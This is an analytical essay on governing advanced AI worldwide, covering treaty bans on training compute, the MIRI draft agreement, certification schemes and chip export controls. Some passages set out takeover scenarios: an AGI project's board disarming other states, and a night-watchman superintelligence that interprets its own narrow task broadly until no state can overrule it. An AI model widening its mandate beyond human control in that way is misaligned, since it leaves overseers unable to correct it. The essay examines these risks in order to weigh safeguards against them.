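The other powers could follow in the same way. If a council member withheld its contribution to block an inspection, the rest might agree on a levy on chip sales. The authority might get its own armed unit after a government kept inspectors out of a site, and members might accept majority voting after vetoes delayed the response to a new training method. If the inspectors then couldn't keep up with the number of sites, the directors might ask for an AI system above the legal limit to help them. The draft already lets the technical body approve larger training runs for activities it considers safe, subject to a veto, and its possible conditions for lifting the ban include a globally monitored AI project. Once such a project produced AGI, the directors might be able to make their rule permanent.

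Caplan describes a similar path for an imaginary world environmental agency. The agency would have to run much of its members' domestic policy to achieve its goals, and he thinks this would make political union substantially more likely. The European Union is the best real example of this path. It grew out of a 1951 treaty on coal and steel among six countries, which created a joint authority that could levy a charge on production. Yet the European Union still has no army, its members must agree unanimously to change its treaties, and Britain left it in 2020.

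The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, suggests that a technical inspectorate can stay narrow for decades. The agency began work in 1957 and monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, but it has never acquired an army or the power to tax. Even after serious failures, when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons, governments did not give it control over their defence. However, Scher and colleagues hold that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once. Under that standard, every near miss would be an argument for giving a global authority more power, and a disaster would be a much stronger one. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both came out of world wars.

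*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that totalitarians could capture a body set up to monitor global risks. It considers a lasting totalitarian regime not particularly likely, partly because the regime's own citizens and the rest of the world would resist. Resistance from the rest of the world depends on states outside the authority's control having their own forces, so force is the most important row in the table. Members can disobey an authority that has a wide scope but no soldiers, but they may be unable to stop one that has disarmed them, even if its official task is small.

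### A leading AI project as a world government

World government could also arrive without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, starts with the first team to build AGI. If the AGI is controllable, the team has to decide whose instructions it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. AGI might then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows (an intelligence explosion). With superintelligence, the board could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board might choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

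The risk depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long it lasts, and how little an AI project relies on outside suppliers. According to Forethought, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could hold back a single government's project by threatening war or refusing to supply parts for making chips. A group of governments would be harder to hold back, since it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain.

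The note draws six conclusions from this scenario, all of them tentative. It favours a project that is:

- led by government, because company boards are not designed to hold political power;
- run by several governments, so that the others can object if one becomes authoritarian;
- limited to a coalition of democracies, partly because Washington would not accept equal votes for the whole world;
- temporary, with a binding date for renegotiation, as the satellite organisation Intelsat had;
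- governed by fixed, weighted votes, since a country could otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens;
- generous to countries outside it, with credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

On democracies, Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. It also argues that moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds far more diversity than extending representation from 100 million to all eight billion. People in the excluded countries may disagree. Forethought admits that governments that fear subjugation might steal the model or attack the project.

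Involving several governments in the project, as recommended, makes a takeover by one leader less likely, but it also leaves fewer outsiders who could stop the project if the whole group went wrong. A treaty authority has the same problem, because each new member makes it more representative but leaves one fewer state outside it.

Caplan doubted that any country could use a breakthrough to reorganise world politics before modern communications spread it to others. At today's pace of research, Chinese developers' average lag of about seven months supports his view. But if AI systems did years of research in a few months, a seven-month lead could be long enough for a country to do this.

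### Whether racing concentrates power more than a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that controlling chips centrally, monitoring training and tracking researchers could all serve authoritarian ends, but they argue that the present course is much worse. On that course, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. A halt would give governments time to decide who should control such a system before it exists.

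The reply applies only if developers can control a superintelligence, which the people who make it doubt. If developers can't, nobody gains power, and the harm is one of the catastrophes the ban is meant to prevent. So the argument is strongest for readers who reject the main case for a halt, because anyone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control should worry a great deal about who controls it.

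The figure of one to ten people is an assertion. Forethought expects a government to step in, and rivals would be a few months behind. Both suggest a larger group, though it might not be much larger, because a head of government and a few advisers could also number fewer than ten.

The halt also has to end some day. Under the draft agreement, two governments would decide when and on what terms, and no rival would be allowed to compete with the project they approved. This is safer than leaving the decision to one company only if members use the halt to settle who will govern the project. The reply is convincing for the years when the ban holds and nobody has AGI, but much less so for the moment when the council permits somebody to build it.

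Governments also have options between racing and a full halt. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that they may lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. He recommends relatively cheap steps now that would keep a later halt possible. An authority limited to such steps would have less power to abuse, but it would also prevent less harm.

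### A break-even calculation

Whether a global authority is worth its danger depends on two yearly risks. Let *a* be the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year without the authority, and *c* the share of that risk it removes. Let *k* be the chance each year that it turns into permanent rule. *E* is the loss from the catastrophe and *L* the loss from permanent rule. The authority is worth having while

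c·a·E > k·L.

Dividing both sides by c·E gives the catastrophe risk at which it stops being worthwhile:

a = k·L / (c·E).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the authority removes half of the risk (*c* = 0.5) and has a 0.2% chance each year of becoming permanent. Let *E* be 100 and *L* be 50. The catastrophe risk starts at 1% a year and halves every five years as researchers learn to control advanced AI, while *k* stays the same.

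| Year | Catastrophe risk *a* | Yearly gain c·a·E | Yearly cost k·L | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.25% | 0.13 | 0.10 | Barely |
| 15 | 0.13% | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |
| 20 | 0.06% | 0.03 | 0.10 | No |

The expected benefit is five times the expected harm at the start, but the two are equal once *a* reaches 0.2%, between the eleventh and twelfth years. After that, the authority does more expected harm than good, even though it works as well as before. If members kept it for fifty years, the chance that it had become permanent would be nearly 10%.

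The date depends heavily on the assumptions. With the 0.03% a year derived from Caplan's estimate for a single world country, the authority would be worthwhile for about 25 years. If *k* started at 0.2% but doubled every ten years as the authority gained powers, it would be worthwhile for less than eight years. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who agrees and sets *L* at 200 would want to close the authority within two years.

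If Scher and colleagues are right about racing, *k* should be net of the risk of permanent rule that the authority removes. Suppose the race carries a 0.3% yearly risk of permanent rule, and the authority removes half of it. The net *k* is then 0.05%, and the authority remains worthwhile for more than 21 years. If the authority removed more risk of permanent rule than it added, it would be worth having at any level of catastrophe risk.

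The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI that a halt delays. If 100 stands for the death of everyone alive, the earlier example of 30 million preventable deaths per year of delay adds almost 0.4 to the yearly harm. The authority would then be only just worthwhile in its first year. This assumes that safe superintelligence would otherwise be available immediately, the assumption most favourable to opponents of a halt.

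The value of *a* does not have to fall either. It could rise if training became cheaper and more countries could host a dangerous project, and the case for the authority would then grow stronger with time. The authority could also become less effective. Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of Hitler's coming invasion. An authority that punished its critics would probably miss more dangerous projects, so *c* would fall as *k* rose.

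Nobody can observe *a* directly. The directors would have the best access to the evidence, but they would also lose their jobs if *a* fell far enough. Suppose *a* is 0.1% and the directors sincerely estimate it at 0.5%. With the first set of numbers, members would believe the gain was two and a half times the cost when it was only half the cost. The members would need a second estimate from people whose careers did not depend on the answer.

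## Writing a narrow worldwide ban that leaves other law to each country

Keeping the worldwide rule to a floor of a few prohibitions limits the powers a global authority needs and helps its members notice sooner if it starts doing something else. The shortest useful floor for AI might be that no government may permit anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A country could accept that and still be a monarchy, ban chatbots from its schools, or let companies sell any AI model that already exists.

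Political philosophers described this structure long before anyone proposed limits on training compute. They wanted people to be able to live in very different ways, but still needed somebody to enforce a few common rules.

### Different communities with one enforcer

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argues that no single society could suit people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso and Moses. His utopia is a framework in which people can start whatever communities they like and leave those they dislike. A community may be communist or strictly religious if its members joined freely. Above the communities is a minimal or "night-watchman" state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. Nozick accepts that a central authority would have to stop one community from invading another,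 settle disputes between them and enforce each person's right to leave.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas tolerates even more in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a group of islands, each an association with its own authority. An association may treat its members in ways that most liberals would condemn, provided they are free to leave, and he thinks they can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by doing so. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to views of this kind that a girl who grows up in such a group without schooling or money has only a formal right to leave. Kukathas doesn't want any single power to control the archipelago, but somebody has to keep the associations from attacking one another or imprisoning people who want to leave.

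In his 2014 essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a world where people who disagree about how to live settle on separate islands. One government above them all prevents wars, deals with harms that spread between islands, such as pollution, and makes sure children hear about the other islands and can move to them.

These enforcers have an easier job than an AI authority would. Everyone can see an invasion, and the enforcers can wait until one begins. A training run is hard to detect from outside the building where it happens, and by the time the harm crosses a border it may be too late to act. An AI floor therefore needs an enforcer that can inspect communities before they have harmed anyone, a much broader power than stopping wars between them.

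Nozick argues that people may forbid an act that is only risky, such as driving by a person with epilepsy, but must compensate the driver for the disadvantage because he might never have hurt anybody. By the same reasoning, countries that give up dangerous AI development should get something in return. Xinhua reports that participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Such pools would be compatible with a ban on large training runs, and they would address a suspicion that has already slowed negotiations. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries saw talk of AI safety as a way to deny them access to the technology, much like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

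### What the MIRI draft forbids

The most detailed attempt to write worldwide minimum rules for AI is the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its main rules depend on how much computing power a developer uses. The last column gives the time 16 H100 chips would need, assuming they run at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format. That is twice the speed used in the earlier estimates.

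| Training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report needed | Up to a week |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, under monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 73 days |

Nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations because it was slightly below what developers used for leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. Developers have already published many of these, and nobody can take them back. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

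For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show the authority its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing before training began, and either could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would therefore need written approval from both a Chinese and an American inspector, unless the authority had exempted medical systems.

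The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The limit comes from the table, since someone with 16 hidden H100-equivalents would need about two years to reach the forbidden level. The limit also spares hobbyists, who almost never own that many. Finding and tracking the chips is a separate problem for inspectors.

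Finally, the draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways to train outside monitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, stays legal.

This list is short compared with everything a government regulates. But the approval rule and the research rule cover much more than the one-sentence ban, and the council of the United States and China could change all of these limits.

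### What came of the call for red lines

Other campaigners tried to get governments to agree on what to ban before anyone designed a system to enforce the ban. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society led the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

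A red line here is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The campaign gives examples of such bans but doesn't endorse any of them. They include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, killing people with autonomous weapons that no human meaningfully controls, mass surveillance, and AI systems that pass themselves off as human.

Only some of these pass the three-question test for a worldwide ban. A nuclear launch passes because it would harm many countries and nobody could undo it. A chatbot that pretends to be a person is a nuisance or a fraud that each country can punish, so it fails. Mass surveillance is worse, but it also fails because it mainly harms people in the country that practises it.

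In early December 2026, with less than a month left, governments had not reached the agreement that the red-lines campaign wanted. They came closest to common terms in Delhi in February, where 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration that describes its measures as voluntary, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială a fost semnat* (2026), a Romanian article based on the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that twelve countries refused to sign on the planned day. The United States came back and signed because the text now called its guidelines voluntary and non-binding, and so lacked the enforcement that the campaign had asked for.

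Governments had a chance to adopt one of the example red lines in November, at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Nearly 100 of the more than 120 countries there wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so the opponents could block the majority. The participants agreed to two more years of discussion, in what Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) calls a softened deal. Governments have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2013.

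Even a resolution with no prohibitions divided the UN that month. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, and that both the United States and the European Union objected.

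The campaign's refusal to choose particular red lines probably helped it attract so many signatures, but it also left diplomats without a text to negotiate. The most promising red line is a ban on giving AI control of nuclear launches. The campaign notes that the United States and China already accept that principle. The ban is easy to state, and neither government seems to want AI to have that control. Getting them to accept a limit on training is much harder because both want powerful AI.

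### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would leave inspection to each country. Their scheme has four steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI and create an International AI Organization.
2. The organisation checks whether each state's own regulators apply the standards. If they do, it certifies the state. It does not certify companies or AI projects.
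3. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states AI chips.
4. After a transition period, the organisation may require states to put these trade bans into their own law to keep their certificates.

Civil aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well a state supervises its airlines, and other countries decide whether planes from that state may land.

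The fourth step makes the scheme harder to abandon. Under most treaties, members have to cooperate to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the burden to the others. Here, a member that stops enforcing the trade bans risks losing its own certificate, so members would have to act together to stop enforcing them.

Certification leaves more room for national differences than the MIRI draft does. Each country could meet the standard in its own way, and its own officials would deal with its companies, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to steal trade secrets. A small state such as Barbados could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf, which would let it take part without training its own AI inspectors.

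It would also be easier to evade. An inspector who checks the regulator may never see the laboratory, so a project could escape notice in a certified state. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence services, because they expect arms control to take longer. But a government that wanted superintelligence for military use would probably develop it in such a programme.

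The standards have not been written yet. Trager and colleagues say their scheme could address harms from algorithmic bias to threats to public safety. If the organisation adopted a bias standard, a country could lose its access to chips because it defined fairness differently from its neighbours. Because the same penalty backs every standard, any group that wants a rule enforced has a reason to get it onto the list. The scheme would be a good way to enforce a few minimum standards, but it would be dangerous if the list grew long.

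### An AI as night watchman

The night-watchman proposal gives enforcement to an AI. Its owners would build a superintelligence, or something close to one, to do only one thing, such as stop anyone from building another. It would leave every country free to govern itself. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a version called a gatekeeper among the possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" with more duties. It would watch for dangerous technologies, help end disease and scarcity, and hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

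A machine enforcing the ban would have no career to protect or relatives to hire. If its instructions were narrow, no council could vote to widen them.

The night watchman's builders would have to create the kind of AI that the ban forbids, and control it well enough to trust it with the world. Much of the reason for the ban would be gone if they could do that, and if they failed, the night watchman would itself be the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. Even an obedient night watchman would have to interpret its task. If it were told to interfere as little as necessary, it would decide what was necessary, and it might conclude that it had to read every researcher's notes. By then no state could overrule it, so it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Its purpose would be as narrow as possible, but nothing would limit how it pursued that purpose.

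The table compares the proposals. The last column matters most for permanent rule.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Whom the enforcer checks | Who could add prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | Data centres, chip makers and researchers | The United States and China |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
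| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Falling below minimum standards not yet written | Governments | The organisation, by a process still to be agreed |
| Night-watchman AI | Building another superintelligence | Anyone the AI thinks it must check | Nobody, but the AI interprets its own task |

### How a fixed limit becomes a wider one

A training limit written into a treaty as a fixed number gets weaker every year because algorithms improve, by a factor of three a year according to Scher and colleagues. The advantage of a number is that everybody can see when somebody changes it.

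The authority could lower the limit to keep up. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, the limit after t years has to be

10²⁴ / gᵗ.

It reaches 10²², the level below which the draft asks for no report at all, when gᵗ = 100, which means

t = ln 100 / ln g.

With g = 3 this takes 4.2 years, and with g = 6 it takes 2.6 years. The table shows each year's limit and how long 16 H100s would need to reach it.

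| Years from now | Limit if g = 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Limit if g = 6 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 14 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |

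The cluster limit would have to fall too, because 16 hidden chips could reach the lower training limit in nine days. The reporting threshold would also have to fall. If the authority cut it a hundredfold along with the training limit, it would be 10²⁰ FLOP, which a student could pass in 28 hours on one rented H100 for about $56. A rule written for a few dozen companies would then cover university coursework, even though the treaty contained no new prohibition.

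Threefold is close to the middle of the range Ho and colleagues estimated. Sixfold is slightly beyond the fast end, but AI systems that do AI research could raise the rate.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, by an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress. After another jump that size, the authority would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³ at once, or accept that developers could legally train much more capable systems.

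A narrow ban can also widen through its definitions. The draft forbids "dangerous AI activities", a term that includes early steps towards superintelligence, and lets the technical body elaborate on what counts. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes things like spellcheckers. The ban can also widen because the draft lists permitted techniques rather than forbidden ones. Any new technique is illegal until the authority approves it, so the authority can widen the ban by doing nothing.

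### Limits on research, speech and thought

Scher and colleagues would restrict research to keep the compute threshold from falling so low that the authority has to monitor home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor them, and they think it would be wrong to try.

The objection is that this moves the ban from machines to ideas, because training a large model is an industrial process while a better training algorithm is mathematics. Under the draft, governments must not help prohibited research by funding it, teaching it or publishing it, so a professor could break the law by giving a lecture. Each government would also set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". A mathematician who found a better method while working on something else would then face officials whose job was to keep it secret. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments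 may wish to extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

They concede that restrictions on research are controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that if the ban limited only computing power, better algorithms would still increase capabilities and the ban would eventually fail. They also hope the rule can be narrow enough to do almost no damage outside AI.

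They also point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this "born secret" rule violates freedom of speech. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombined DNA.

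The precedents show that democracies have restricted research, but they are weaker evidence that the restrictions work. Scher and colleagues also cite the American export rule that treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996. Supporters of the encryption program PGP got around it by printing the source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, where volunteers scanned it back into a computer. Ideas cross borders far more easily than chips. Nuclear secrets were also easier to keep, because knowing how a bomb works doesn't help much without plutonium or enriched uranium. A better training algorithm is useful to anyone with enough chips, and it also reduces the number of chips they need.

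Most proposed improvements to training methods need experiments on many chips, so a narrower rule could let the authority limit those experiments without regulating lectures, papers or conversation. If the ban on large runs slowed progress from threefold to 1.8-fold a year, the training limit would reach 10²² in about eight years instead of four. Nobody knows whether the ban would slow progress that much, and it would do little against a sudden theoretical insight. But eight years would be enough time for members to find out whether progress was slowing before they gave anyone the power to police speech.

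People who are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone will find this reckless, which is reasonable given their assumptions. Someone who puts that risk at 1% has much better reason to refuse the limits on teaching and publishing. Those limits would also weaken the protection against permanent rule, because the authority would have to know what people write and say to one another to enforce them, and it could use that knowledge to find its critics.

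### Tests for each clause

A negotiator can check that each proposed prohibition names an act inspectors can measure, names the harm it is meant to prevent, and cannot be extended without the members' new consent.

An act is measurable if two inspectors from rival countries would usually reach the same answer from the same evidence. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP meets this test, but the draft's restriction on "research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) does not, because competent scientists disagree about what would count. Numerical limits also need careful drafting. The limit on further training applies to each run, so the treaty should state whether ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model count as one. Otherwise a developer could use nine times the permitted amount without breaking the rule.

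Naming the harm prevents officials from using a rule for other purposes. A clause against uncontrolled superintelligence gives inspectors no reason to collect evidence about a company's taxes or a newspaper's sources. But inspectors can't measure that harm directly, because the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Similarly, police can stop a driver at 150 kilometres an hour without waiting for a crash, but they don't charge the driver with manslaughter. Crossing the training limit should let the authority stop the run and inspect the site, but prosecutors should have to prove intent before anyone faces the gravest penalties.

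The MIRI draft does worst on consent, since two governments can change everyone's obligations. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, handles consent better. If its members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on a gas already on the list, and the decision binds all members. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used an amendment in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, the replacement gases that worsen global warming.

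An AI treaty could copy this with one change. Because a training limit can end up restricting coursework if it is lowered far enough, the power to lower it needs a floor. Members might vote to lower the limit as far as 10²³ FLOP, which it would reach in about two years if it kept pace with algorithms improving threefold a year. Lowering it further, or adding a new item such as a limit on research, would require every member to ratify again. For a sudden breakthrough, the authority could keep the draft's power to issue a 30-day emergency order, but the whole membership would have to approve an extension.

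Some countries won't ratify a new limit, and if it binds only those that do, developers could move to the others. Members would then have to choose between leaving that gap in the ban and imposing a rule that some of them never accepted. The Geneva talks show how requiring everyone to agree can block change. But governments are more likely to join a treaty if they know that others can't rewrite it after they sign.

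## Using control of AI chips in place of a central authority

Whoever enforces a training limit needs something they can find and withhold. Anyone can copy algorithms and finished models, but AI chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Some researchers therefore hope that the countries where those companies operate could enforce a worldwide ban without creating a global authority, by supplying chips only to buyers who accept the ban.

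*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the usual reasons for controlling chips. A large training run takes thousands of them and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, while data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. Officials can also count chips and calculate the maximum computation they could perform. In a standard number format, 770 H100s can't perform more than about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, whatever their owner claims. A few companies also dominate several stages of chip production.

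A count doesn't show what the chips are doing, though. The same 770 could be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, so a ban that allows ordinary use also needs some way to check what the chips in the data centre are running.

### The four stages of the supply chain

The AI chip supply chain has at least four hardware chokepoints, which are stages controlled by so few firms that governments can deny access there.

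| Stage | Main firms | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography (printing the finest patterns on silicon) | ASML (Netherlands) | The only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung and Intel | TSMC made over 90% of advanced chips in 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all of it; SK Hynix made over half in 2025 |
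| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD (US), Huawei (China) | Nvidia's designs supply over half of the world's AI computing power |

The figure for TSMC's share comes from CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It is three years old, but outside China only Samsung and Intel make comparable chips in volume.

No country controls the whole chip supply chain, but the United States has influence over most of it. The Dutch company ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in California. The United States also claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American software or tools. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power kept that claim worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government can therefore order TSMC, in Taiwan, not to make a chip for a Chinese customer.

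Stopping chip deliveries hurts a buyer within months, but stopping deliveries of lithography machines may take years to have an effect because existing factories keep running. Neither measure disables chips that people already own.

### Licences, and what happened to the H200

Export licences are the only one of these controls that governments already use on a large scale. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales could not reduce the supply to American customers, and China could receive at most half as many chips as those customers did. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. The chips had to pass independent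 tests in the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff on them.

None of these conditions limited what a buyer could train. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about eight months. A licence could include a safety condition, but so far the US government has used licences to protect the country's lead, chip supply for American customers, and its own revenue.

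The buyer's government can also refuse the chips. Li (2026) reported in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that deliveries were negligible even though Washington had licensed more buyers. Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

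Congress now wants to make these controls harder to loosen. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
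- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. After a period of negotiation, the United States would impose controls on foreign companies itself.

None of the bills is law yet. They gained support after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, the operator under investigation for smuggling. Huang resigned in November and returned 11 days later. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), and other Chinese officials warned that more controls would disrupt global supply chains.

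### Finding chips after the sale

A licence covers a sale, but the buyer can then move the chip, resell it or rent it out. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for.

The simplest check is a register of chip owners. No worldwide register exists, though The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A register that relies on what owners declare can reveal honest mistakes but not smuggling.

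Location checks would test those declarations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip answers with a cryptographic signature that proves which chip it is.
3. The server measures how long the answer took. Nothing travels faster than light, so each millisecond of round trip puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away.

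Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. If a chip's answer reaches a landmark in Singapore in under 13 milliseconds, it can't have come from there. A smuggler can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is and should lead to a visit.

Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, it probably needs a firmware update and fewer than 500 landmarks, but no new hardware. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost at under $1 million for several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the location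 is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify a country but not a building.

Nvidia long resisted controls built into its chips, with the public position "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026, its trade association called tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

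The kill-switch objection doesn't apply to this bill. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out requiring a kill switch. The objection may apply to a bill Foster plans for 2027, which would make each advanced processor check for a valid licence before it runs, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). China has the same fear about kill switches. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in an earlier chip, but Nvidia denied having built them.

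On 30 November Nvidia dropped its opposition to tracking. It will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, but even if each equalled two H100s, they would make up under 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

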